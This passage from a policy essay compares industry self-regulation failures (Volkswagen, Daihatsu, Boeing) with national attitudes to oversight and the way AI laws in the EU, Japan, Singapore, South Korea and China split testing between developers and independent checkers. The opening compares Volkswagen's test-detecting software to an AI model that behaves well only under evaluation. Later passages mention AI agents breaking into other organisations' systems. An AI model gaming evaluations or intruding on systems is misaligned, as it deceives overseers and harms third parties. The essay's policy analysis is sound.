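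Approval before sale can fail too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European authorities had approved these cars, and so had American emissions officials, who, unlike NHTSA, certify vehicles before sale. Independent researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model that behaves well only when it is being evaluated would pass the same kind of test.

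### Test results the Japanese state accepted

Japan also approves types of vehicle before sale, but it lets manufacturers run many of the tests and accepts their data. In 2023 a whistleblower revealed that Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, had rigged side-collision tests. An independent committee then found 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models, some of which Daihatsu built for other brands. The oldest irregularity dated from 1989. In some tests, staff had set off an airbag with a timer instead of letting the car's sensor trigger it. The committee blamed intense pressure to meet development schedules.

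The transport ministry asked other makers to examine their own records, and in June 2024 it announced that Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had also found irregularities, which varied in seriousness. In one kind of collision test, Toyota had used a heavier barrier than the rules specified, which made the test harsher but still broke the rules. After checking Daihatsu's cars again, the ministry let the company resume shipping most of them and withdrew approval for three types.

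Most of the cars were therefore safer than the unreliable paperwork gave reason to expect. But the state had accepted that paperwork for over thirty years without noticing the problem, and found out because an employee spoke up. Similarly, if an AI developer sends a regulator its own test results, the regulator may need some way to repeat the tests, or at least protected employees who would report wrong results. Japan's AI policy relies heavily on companies' cooperation, and its policymakers can learn from the car industry's experience.

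### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

The Deepwater Horizon commission considered American aviation a good example of government and industry sharing experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers approve technical data on its behalf, because there are too few specialists for the agency to hire all it needs and the engineers who design an aircraft know it best. According to the commission, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flights increased ten- to twentyfold. The risk per flight must have fallen by a factor of about 30 or more, though better engines, radar and training contributed.

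The commission published its praise in January 2011. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a sensor gave a false reading and software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots had not been told enough about that software.

By then Boeing, not the FAA, was choosing and managing the engineers who acted for the regulator. After an investigation, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee criticised this in 2020 as excessive delegation. During development, Boeing had made the software about four times as powerful as the version the FAA's safety specialists first considered, and key officials didn't learn of the change. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, about four in ten of the delegated engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing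 admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Delegation had coexisted with excellent safety for decades, so the 737 MAX doesn't prove that it always fails, but it does show what the earlier success depended on. The delegated engineers had to be able to make decisions their managers disliked, and the FAA needed enough expertise to notice when an important change had reached it late or not at all. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who could act for it and barred companies from interfering with those people. An AI developer whose staff work alongside a regulator's evaluators would face the same two difficulties, and a model can change much faster than an aircraft.

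### Toasters, chargers and who counted the failures

In the European Union, the makers of most household electrical goods test and certify their own products, and put the CE mark on them to declare that they meet EU requirements. Some makers also pay an independent laboratory to test and certify the product.

In the best-known comparison, the international trade federation of testing laboratories bought ordinary electrical products and tested them over several years. It reported safety-critical failures in about 17% of self-declared products and fewer than 1% of independently certified ones. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the federation's members sell certification, so they benefit from this result. Makers who pay for an optional certificate are also probably more careful already, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the certificate caused. A market regulator's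 random audit of both groups would be more convincing.

Even if the whole gap were real, it would support only a narrow conclusion. A laboratory can test whether a child could touch a live part of a charger because there is a standard to test against and the question has a definite answer. Much of what people want from AI systems still lacks both. The comparison may apply best to simple properties with repeatable tests, such as whether a chatbot gives a minor sexual content or whether a hiring tool's shortlisting gap is below a legal limit.

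### What the better cases share

In the arrangements that seem to have worked, someone who wasn't under deadline pressure saw how the product or plant performed. INPO's visiting peers do this at reactors, and the FAA's own specialists did it while delegation worked. By contrast, Responsible Care's members only sent in forms, and the Japanese ministry only received test results.

An independent check can come from inside the same organisation. After a US Navy submarine sank in 1963, the Navy split authority three ways under a system called SUBSAFE. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and has since lost none that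 SUBSAFE certified. Submarines also improved in other ways, and the Navy, unlike Boeing, has no competitors. But at Boeing, the engineers who acted for the regulator answered to the company, and the contrast suggests that people who can reject a design must not report to the people who want it approved.

Bad results also had to have consequences. Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes use the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners to discipline members. He says they also have clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules. In early Australian research, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) identified a related weakness in Responsible Care, which is that each company gains if the others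 do the work (a collective-action problem).

Shared reputation led nuclear operators to inspect one another harshly, but it led the chemical association to write codes that it didn't enforce. King and Lenox explain that a trade association can protect a reputation by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem. This is easier when the public can't see the problem. A reactor accident or a plane crash is hard to hide, while a factory's excess emissions are visible mainly to people who read government data. Among AI failures, an agent's attack on another company would be hard to hide, like a reactor accident, while subtle bias in a ranking would be hard to see, like the emissions.

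Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few and suffer for one another's mistakes, so an INPO for AI is not absurd. Unlike nuclear operators, they compete hard for the same customers and have no shared insurance bill. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors and meet regularly, which are two of King's ingredients, but they have no regulator like the NRC to order a shutdown if the auditors find something bad.

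## How attitudes toward intrusive oversight differ between countries

American nuclear operators let one another's engineers inspect and grade their plants. National stereotypes, such as that Germans guard their privacy or that Japanese employees defer to the company, are often used to predict whether AI developers and the public elsewhere would accept something similar, but one person can feel differently about different kinds of oversight. A recruiter at a supermarket chain might resent software that times how long she spends on each CV, approve of police cameras on the road outside, and want a government laboratory to test the hiring tool she uses. These views are consistent, because the software monitors her, the cameras monitor everyone, and the laboratory would check a company on her behalf.

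How people feel about being monitored themselves matters mostly for a developer's engineers, who might work less hard if they are monitored. Opinions about audits of companies affect whether voters would accept a government that took developers at their word. People often cite opinions about police cameras when they argue about national differences, but those opinions are a poor guide to how engineers or voters would react.

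### East and West Germans in the same game

Comparing two countries rarely shows what causes a difference between them, because their laws, incomes and histories differ too. The division of Germany was closer to an experiment. East and West Germans largely shared a history until 1945, then lived under very different governments until 1990. In the East, the secret police spied on citizens on a huge scale, schools taught obedience, and workers had little say over their tasks. In the West, schools encouraged pupils to debate, and unions could strike.

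In *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report an online version of the control game that they ran in February 2011 with 721 Germans, mostly employed university graduates. An agent chose an effort from 1 to 10. An effort of 1 left the agent with 99 units and the principal with 1, while an effort of 7 gave each of them 75. The principal could leave the choice free or set a minimum of 2 or 3. Agents chose an effort for each case before learning the principal's decision, and they played ten rounds with a new partner each time.

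The table gives the average effort of people who spent their childhood and adult life in one part of Germany. "Older" means born before 1980, and "younger" means born in the 1980s.

| Group | No minimum | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older East Germans | 3.58 | 4.10 | 4.50 |
| Older West Germans | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.79 |
| Younger East Germans | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.63 |
| Younger West Germans | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.57 |

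Requiring a minimum effort of 3 raised average effort by 0.92 among older East Germans. Among older West Germans it lowered the average by 0.07, so the generous agents cut back slightly more in total than the selfish ones had to add. Both groups gave similar amounts when left free, so the difference came from how they reacted to control.

About 33% of older West German agents reacted badly to control in most rounds, compared with 12% of older East Germans. Those who reacted badly cut their effort by similar amounts in both groups. East and West Germans born in the 1980s didn't differ significantly, and neither did students from two eastern and two western cities in a follow-up experiment.

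Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer conclude that living under a coercive state makes people less likely to resent control, and that parents hardly pass this on to their children. If they are right, a population's attitude to oversight can change within a generation when its institutions change. That would be strong evidence against explaining such attitudes by national character, since both groups they compared are German.

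The older groups were small, however, with 47 East German and 73 West German agents in the first round and only 25 and 54 usable ones in the last, partly because the researchers excluded choices made against a computer that replaced a partner who had dropped out. The older West Germans also included fewer women and more self-employed people, although adjusting for these differences barely changed the result.

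Another explanation is that the people who hated control most had left East Germany. Roughly three million people moved out before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have been more tolerant of supervision from the start. The experiment can't easily rule this out. The younger groups were similar, which makes deep cultural differences from before 1945 a less likely explanation, but selective emigration is also consistent with this if children pick up these attitudes more from school and friends than from their parents.

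### Germans and enforced pandemic rules

An abstract game may not tell us much about rules that affect people's lives. In spring 2020, an online survey asked 4,799 people across Germany about five COVID-19 measures: a contact-tracing app, vaccination, limits on contacts, limits on travel, and masks. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) compared how willing respondents were to follow each measure if the government strongly recommended it and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

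For each measure, about half of the respondents gave the same answer whether or not it was enforced. The share who agreed less under enforcement ranged from 25% for travel limits to 40% for the app, while the share who agreed more ranged from 12% for the app to 28% for masks. Enforcement halved full agreement to use the app, from 36% to 18%, and nearly doubled the strongest opposition, from 22% to 41%. Only 7% of people reacted against enforcement on all five measures, so control aversion depended a good deal on the measure. Responses to the app and vaccination differed somewhat from responses to the other three, perhaps because people found their enforcement more intrusive.

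People who distrusted the government reacted more strongly against enforcement on every measure, and so did people who thought most other people could be trusted. Schmelz suggests that the trusting group expected their neighbours to behave well without being forced, and took enforcement as a sign that the government thought badly of its citizens.

She infers that enforcement might meet less resistance in South Korea, where trust in government is high, than in Colombia, where it is low. She also warns that it could do more damage in Denmark or Norway, where people trust one another. But Danes and Norwegians also tend to trust their governments, so her results don't clearly predict how they would react. She surveyed only Germans, and a pattern among individuals in one country may not hold between countries.

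Older East Germans were again less averse to control than older West Germans, by 13% to 16% of a standard deviation on every measure except masks. This difference is small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older West German would be more control-averse than a randomly chosen older East German about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. Knowing where an engineer grew up would therefore barely help a manager predict the engineer's reaction to an audit.

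The difference between East and West appears to last longer in the survey than in the experiment. From the survey, Schmelz estimates that the two would need about three generations to converge fully if the trend is linear, whereas the experiment showed no significant gap among people born in the 1980s. This may be partly because she divided the generations at 1970 in the survey, so people born in the 1970s count as younger there but older in the experiment.

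Surveys also measure only what people say, but Schmelz could check one answer against behavior. Germany launched a voluntary tracing app in June 2020, and within six weeks people had installed it on about 37% of the phones that could run it, close to the 36% who had fully agreed to use a voluntary app. She had no such check on the answers about enforcement, because the app stayed voluntary. People who dislike a rule may still obey it, and in other German research that she cites, the vast majority said they would comply with compulsory masks.

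### Two job offers in three countries

In *Investigating Cultural Differences in Employee Privacy Perceptions*, Kolarik (2025) offered 61 workers in Britain, France and Japan a choice between two nearly identical invented jobs. One employer monitored everyone, and the other let staff opt out.

Kolarik used two scores from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared national values by surveying IBM staff. Individualism measures how far people are expected to look after themselves and their close family. Power distance measures how far people accept unequal power. Britain scores 89 out of 100 for individualism, France 71 and Japan 46. Kolarik found that each extra point of individualism was associated with 4.6% higher odds of choosing optional monitoring, while power distance had no significant effect.

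The published totals imply that 14 of 20 British participants, 15 of 20 French and 8 of 21 Japanese chose the job with optional monitoring. If three more Japanese participants had chosen it, it would have had a majority in all three countries. Kolarik recruited people through LinkedIn and personal networks, so they may not be representative of their countries, and he advises caution about the size of the effects.

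The regression also can't show that individualism caused the differences between countries. Everyone in a country has the same scores, so each score has only three values. A model with a constant and two scores can reproduce any three national percentages exactly, whatever caused them. Average rainfall would fit just as well as individualism, as long as it wasn't an exact linear function of the other score. The British and French results slightly contradict the hypothesis, since Britain has the higher individualism score but a slightly lower share who chose optional monitoring.

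These differences could instead come from national law, since people may prefer what they are used to. French and British employers must justify monitoring, and French law restricts tracking staff during working hours, while Japanese employers have more discretion if they disclose the purpose. Earlier research is also divided. Some studies that Kolarik reviews found that people in individualist countries worry less about privacy, but one concluded that earlier samples were too small and that individualism has no link to privacy concerns.

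Japanese participants who accepted compulsory monitoring mostly gave shared benefits and collaboration as their reasons, and some said that the employer had been open about it. British ones mentioned work ethic and accountability, and French ones overtime pay. Trust and fairness came up in all three countries. A developer introducing monitoring in several countries could probably learn more by asking its staff what would make it fair than by looking up each country's score.

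### Cameras on the road

China is the usual example of a country that accepts surveillance. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared opinions of traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States. Of 720 responses, it excluded those that were unfinished, hurried or from people elsewhere, and analysed the remaining 601, about 200 from each region.

Participants rated their acceptance of three systems on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI recognises accidents and violations and identifies the people involved, and officers act on that information. The third also shows offenders' faces, names and ID details on a roadside screen. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for age and gender.

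| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Participants in China, Europe and the United States accepted ordinary cameras about equally. Adding AI lowered acceptance by 0.93 points in Europe and 1.12 in the United States but not in China. Even Chinese participants liked AI analysis less when it was combined with public shaming. Europeans and Americans also thought the AI system less capable and less transparent than human operators, so they opposed it partly because they expected it to work badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that people everywhere have had decades to get used to ordinary cameras. If so, the gap over AI cameras might narrow as those cameras spread.

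Their sample also has weaknesses. They recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, and they collected no information about education. They offered the survey only in English and Chinese, so Europeans comfortable in English were probably overrepresented. They treated Europe as a single region, although attitudes might differ between countries with very different histories of policing.

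People from different countries may also use rating scales differently. Chinese participants' average scores for capability, transparency and acceptance all fell between 4.77 and 5.07, whichever system they were rating. Perhaps they saw little difference between the systems, or perhaps they tended to give moderate answers to everything. A tendency to agree with every statement is less likely to explain their acceptance scores, because two of the four acceptance questions were negative, such as whether such systems should be illegal. Someone who agreed with everything would have scored near the middle of the scale.

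Fear of criticising the state could also explain part of the gap between countries. In 2024 the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that more than 90% of people in two surveys in China expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. They also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal their view of any one statement. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%. A question about traffic cameras is much less sensitive than one about the party, and the Chinese participants did criticise public shaming. But surveys that ask directly about state surveillance probably overestimate support wherever criticism is risky, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to collectivist values.

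Even a perfect measure of these opinions wouldn't show how people feel about checks on AI companies. Someone who accepts AI cameras because they make roads safer might still insist that an outside laboratory test the cameras for false identifications.

### Who should check AI companies

The largest international survey on AI and trust is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, but only about 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Roughly four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as independent checks and human oversight. KPMG sells assurance services, so it stands to benefit from this result.

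People can support regulation without having confidence in regulators. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country 55% did. About nine in ten Indians did, compared with roughly one in five Greeks, and Americans split almost evenly. More people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively than trusted the United States or China.

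Fewer polls ask who should do the testing. In a 2025 American survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, about four in five people wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Roughly seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. This is the closest any of these polls comes to asking whether trust in the developer could replace an audit, and most Americans said no. But the survey covers only one country, and most respondents had probably never had to weigh what testing costs.

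All three surveys predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents may have raised support for checks. People's answers also depend on which trade-offs they consider. Someone who says independent experts should test AI might change their mind if testing delayed a cancer drug, or if the only available experts worked for the developer's competitors.

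Trust in AI companies may vary between people as much as between countries. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,259 users of AI technologies. Consistently across countries, people trusted AI and large technology companies more if they had a positive attitude to AI or if using technology made them feel connected to others. Confidence in using AI predicted trust in only some countries. Participants' average age ranged from 37 in South Africa to 52 in Ireland, so a simple comparison of national averages would partly reflect age differences.

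### Why distrustful societies regulate more

Greeks who doubt that their government can regulate AI may still want it to try. The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer argued in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that distrustful people usually want more regulation. They compared how heavily each country's government regulated, for example in the number of steps needed to open a business, with the share of its people who said that most others could be trusted. Countries with less trust had more regulation, and their citizens wanted more state intervention even when they thought officials were corrupt.

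In the economists' model, distrust and regulation reinforce each other. People decide, usually early in life, whether to make the effort to become "civic". Uncivic people who start businesses harm others, for instance by polluting, so citizens who expect many such businesses vote for rules that restrict who can open one. But the rules also let uncivic officials demand bribes. This reduces the benefit of being civic, so fewer people make the effort.

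A simplified example with invented numbers shows how similar societies can become very different. Suppose an uncivic business does 10 units of harm if it is unregulated, and regulating any business does 3 units of harm through delays and bribes. Citizens then want regulation once more than 30% of businesses are uncivic. Suppose also that raising an honest child takes parents 1 unit of effort, and that honesty brings the child 2 units of benefit in an open economy but only 0.5 where permits go to whoever pays for them. A society that starts with 20% uncivic businesses stays unregulated, and parents keep teaching honesty. One that starts with 40% regulates, and parents stop teaching honesty, which justifies people's distrust.

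The two societies have the same preferences and differ only in where they started, so this explanation of national differences doesn't require one population to like rules more than another. It also suggests that a government in a low-trust country can't fix the problem just by abolishing the rules, since the uncivic businesses would remain. The economists checked this explanation against countries that left socialism after 1989 and found changes in opinion consistent with it.

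Most of the evidence is a correlation between countries, and poverty or a history of bad government could cause both distrust and heavy regulation. Counting the steps needed to open a shop also measures a different kind of regulation from safety tests for powerful AI models. The feedback from regulation to distrust is hard to apply to AI because the theory depends on how millions of families bring up their children. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their conduct could change with the next chief executive.

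The theory fits Schmelz's results better than it first appears to. In both, people who trust strangers see less need for enforcement. Schmelz found that distrust of government made people resist rules that applied to themselves, whereas Aghion and colleagues mostly asked about rules for businesses. Distrust could lead someone both to resist a compulsory app on her own phone and to want strict inspection of the company that wrote it. Politicians who cite public hostility to surveillance as a reason to leave AI companies alone may therefore have misread that hostility.

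### Democracy, income or culture

Attitudes to AI itself also differ between countries, and people in many emerging economies are more enthusiastic. The working paper *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined the 47-country survey with an index that rates each country's democracy from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, trusted it less and thought it less trustworthy.

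Before any adjustment, a country five points higher on the index scored about 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on these scales, which run to 7. After adjustment for income, age, education and knowledge of AI, the gap shrank to 0.2 to 0.3 points, and the link with trust was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for democracy also removed 35% to 40% of the gap between emerging and advanced economies.

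Kiss and Rosa-García then added a measure of individualism, available for 42 of the countries. With the other factors included, individualism had no measurable link with acceptance of AI and only a weak one with perceived trustworthiness, while democracy remained linked to both. This is some evidence against the popular contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures. But the analysis uses about a dozen factors to explain only 42 data points, and many of the factors are correlated, since rich countries tend to be democratic and individualist, so no statistical adjustment can reliably separate their effects.

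They suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions by the state may ask for fewer explanations from a machine. Alternatively, AI may offer more to people whose doctors and schools are overstretched, or people in authoritarian countries may be more careful about what they tell pollsters. The link held when Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy scores from 2017, so the recent spread of AI can't be the whole explanation. Trusting AI also isn't the same as trusting its makers to go unchecked, since people may trust AI because someone inspects it, just as they may trust planes for that reason.

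Differences within a country can be as large as those people attribute to culture. In Pew's 2025 survey, a little over half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with just over a third of Democrats. The gap probably reflected which party was in power more than any lasting difference in values, so it could reverse after an election.

Organisations often act against national stereotypes. US nuclear operators set up their own intrusive inspections, despite Americans' reputation for resisting intrusion. Daihatsu rigged its safety tests, although Japanese companies are known for careful compliance. In both cases, incentives seem to explain more than national attitudes.

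An AI developer's engineers come from many countries and often work in the same office, so a national average is a poor guide to how they would respond to an auditor. Nobody seems to have run a better test, in which one company would introduce the same audit at different, randomly chosen times in its offices in several countries and compare how much voluntary safety work staff did before and after.

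## How countries divide the work between trust and verification

Governments have to decide who checks AI systems before there is better evidence about national attitudes, and so far most have left the job to companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, official guidance, strategies and unpassed bills written by 30 July 2026. It looks at what they say about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots. The twenty jurisdictions include the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, India and Kenya. The sample leaves out China and the United States, where companies build the most capable models. The US government relies mainly on the voluntary White House accord.

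The mapping includes 136 provisions that direct someone to evaluate a system or verify a claim about it. Ninety of these (66%) name self-assessment, and 30 (22%) allow for an independent third party. Some offer a choice and count in both groups. Only six are in binding law, and only four of those require anyone to carry out a test or an audit. Across all topics in the mapping, which also include prohibitions and incident reporting, 22% of provisions are binding.

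These figures count provisions in documents, so a long guideline with many sections adds more to the total than a short, strict law. New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. Schwab and colleagues also couldn't tell whether anyone complied. But self-assessment provisions outnumber those for independent checking by three to one, so self-assessment would probably still be more common under a different way of counting.

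Most of the provisions also name a type of test, such as red-teaming, without specifying what counts as passing, and hiring an outsider wouldn't solve that problem.

### Self-assessment in the EU's AI Act

The EU has the most demanding law in the mapping, but most makers of high-risk systems there will still check their own work. The AI Act treats a stand-alone system as high-risk if it serves certain purposes in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The hiring tool falls under employment.

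Before selling the tool in Europe, the software company must complete a conformity assessment, the legal procedure that shows a product meets the rules. For employment systems, the Act prescribes "internal control", which means the company's own staff do the assessment and no outsider has to examine the tool before it is sold. The staff check that the company's quality management and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and record-keeping, and that the company built the tool as documented. The company then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

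Internal control applies to seven of the eight areas. Biometric systems may need a notified body, but a maker that fully applies the EU's official technical standards can usually choose internal control instead. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's approval procedure, so notified bodies will still examine a good deal of high-risk AI.

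Lawmakers explain in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. The European Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas. The EU therefore limited outside assessment mostly because qualified checkers were scarce, which was also why the Federal Aviation Administration delegated approvals to manufacturers' engineers.

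A company that assesses itself still answers to public authorities. It has to keep its documentation for ten years, and national authorities can demand to see it. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Infrequent checks are likely to be the weak point. Several member states were late even in naming the authorities that would carry them out.

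The Act also requires human oversight. Under Article 14, the software company has to design the tool so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the supermarket chain has to assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Laux's principle of justification would require someone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, but the Act doesn't.

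None of these duties applies to the hiring tool yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the hiring tool and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until December 2027, a European supermarket that buys the tool relies on the seller's word, backed by older laws on data protection and discrimination.

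In the EU, separate duties already apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, identified mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues note that the detailed rules do not require a third party even for these models. But the EU's AI Office can supervise and fine these developers, and it has hired METR to help assess the risk of losing control of a model.

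Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and only the AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably better known for testing frontier models, but it tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't make a company change one.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September, contains no penalties. Article 16 lets the government collect information about AI and analyse cases in which improper use violated people's rights. The government can then respond with guidance, advice and "other necessary measures". Another article calls for companies that use AI to cooperate.

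The government published guidelines under the law in December 2025. *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes them as voluntary principles that set no mandatory standards and don't define "appropriate" use of AI. The guidelines encourage companies to set up management systems in line with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and to give users the information they need, which may include warnings against misuse that could cause discrimination in hiring. If the software company sold its tool in Osaka, it would be expected to warn the supermarket about bias, but it wouldn't have to show anyone a bias test.

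The guidelines don't mention publicly naming companies that behave badly, although press reports had suggested the government might do this. Companies still have some reason to follow the guidelines. Clifford Chance points out that nobody knows how far "other necessary measures" could go. It adds that following the guidelines would count in directors' favour if an AI system caused harm and someone questioned whether they had done their duty.

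The government has used similar methods for other AI problems. In August 2026 it presented a draft code on intellectual property. The Jiji Press report *ＡＩ事業者は学習データ開示＝政府、知財保護へ基本指針案* describes the code as non-binding. Developers that accept it, including foreign ones serving Japan, would notify the government and publish information about their training data. They would have to explain any departure from the code.

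### A request that X didn't answer

In January 2026, people around the world were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the platform that hosts Grok, to improve its safeguards, and sent it written questions. On 16 January, according to CNA's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said X had not yet responded. Bernama reported that the government might issue formal guidance under the AI law if nothing improved. The government had so far only made requests, and formal guidance, its strongest tool under that law, is advisory.

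xAI had announced restrictions two days earlier, but it is hard to credit Japan for them. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, Canada, the EU and California were investigating. The Straits Times' *Musk’s Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images* reports that Onoda considered the restrictions inadequate, because people could still make such images.

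By the autumn, the government's own advisers doubted that voluntary cooperation was enough. The news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the minutes of a working group's 28 October meeting in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Members thought that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked only in some places, and that the time might have come to make some disclosure compulsory. One difficulty was that Article 16 presupposes that someone's rights have already been violated, so it is doubtful whether officials could use it to request a report about harm that might be about to happen.

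*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that on 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on other media's accounts of the draft, companies can currently choose whether to answer the government's inquiries, and the draft acknowledges that some haven't cooperated. The article reports that the new duties would apply only to highly capable services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Their providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and report serious harm to the government.

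The government would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored this without a valid reason, the government would issue an order. It could punish only companies that disobeyed an order or a demand for a report. This follows the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but the maximum penalty looks low. The newspaper Nikkei reported that fines would reach up to 100 million yen, about $627,000, although the official text gives no figure. The panel hasn't decided whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises.

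Japan still has no fines for AI developers, as the bill is not due to go to parliament until 2027. Even if it passes, compliance would generally remain voluntary. The hiring tool would almost certainly fall outside the new duties, because it couldn't be used to attack infrastructure such as a power station.

### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore publishes unusually specific instructions for testing AI but doesn't require companies to follow them. Its AI Verify toolkit lets a company test its own system, and a 2026 "starter kit" covers applications built on language models. The methods include checking whether an attacker can hide instructions in a document the system reads. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to learn how such tests work in practice. The government has also committed to testing frontier models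 itself, and its framework for generative AI proposes baseline safety tests and eventually a way to accredit testers.

AI Verify offers companies a good deal of free help, but careless ones can ignore it. If a good report becomes a selling point, a supermarket buying software would need to know whether the seller had shown it every report or only the best one.

Of the jurisdictions in the mapping that wrote their own rules, South Korea has gone furthest towards binding ones after the EU. Its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and manage risks. The requirement applies only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, are among the most advanced, and pose severe risks. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power, so a model could be subject to strict rules in the EU but not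 in South Korea.

The Korean law treats hiring as a "high-impact" use, which requires human supervision and risk management. The software company must determine for itself whether its tool is high-impact, though it can ask the ministry to confirm. Article 30 requires companies only to make an effort to get high-impact AI verified or certified in advance. This wording may explain why Schwab and colleagues count the article among the binding provisions that reach a model's builder, yet state in their summary that nobody outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers. Fines are at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

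China comes closest to routine state testing before release. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion has had to assess its security and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company should test the chatbot on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers should be acceptable. Officials then test the chatbot themselves before allowing its launch.

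China does verify chatbots, but much of the testing concerns what they tell people, including about politics. The test questions cover discrimination and trade secrets as well as threats to state power and "core socialist values". A chatbot could pass and still be able to help someone break into a computer network, because an outside check protects people only from the problems the checker looks for. The rules also don't cover recruitment software that an employer uses internally. Under China's data protection law, a company that uses such software to make automated decisions has to assess the effects itself.

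| Place | Who checks the hiring tool before use | Who checks a leading general-purpose model before release | Penalty for ignoring the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Its maker, from December 2027 | Its developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Japan | Its maker, if it follows the guidelines | Its developer, if it follows the guidelines | None, though a bill would add fines |
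| Singapore | Its maker, or a tester it hires, if it wants to | Its developer, though the government plans tests of its own | None under the AI frameworks |
| South Korea | Its maker, which also judges whether the tool is high-impact | Its developer | Up to 30 million won |
| China | The company that uses it | Its developer and then the internet regulator, if it serves the public | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

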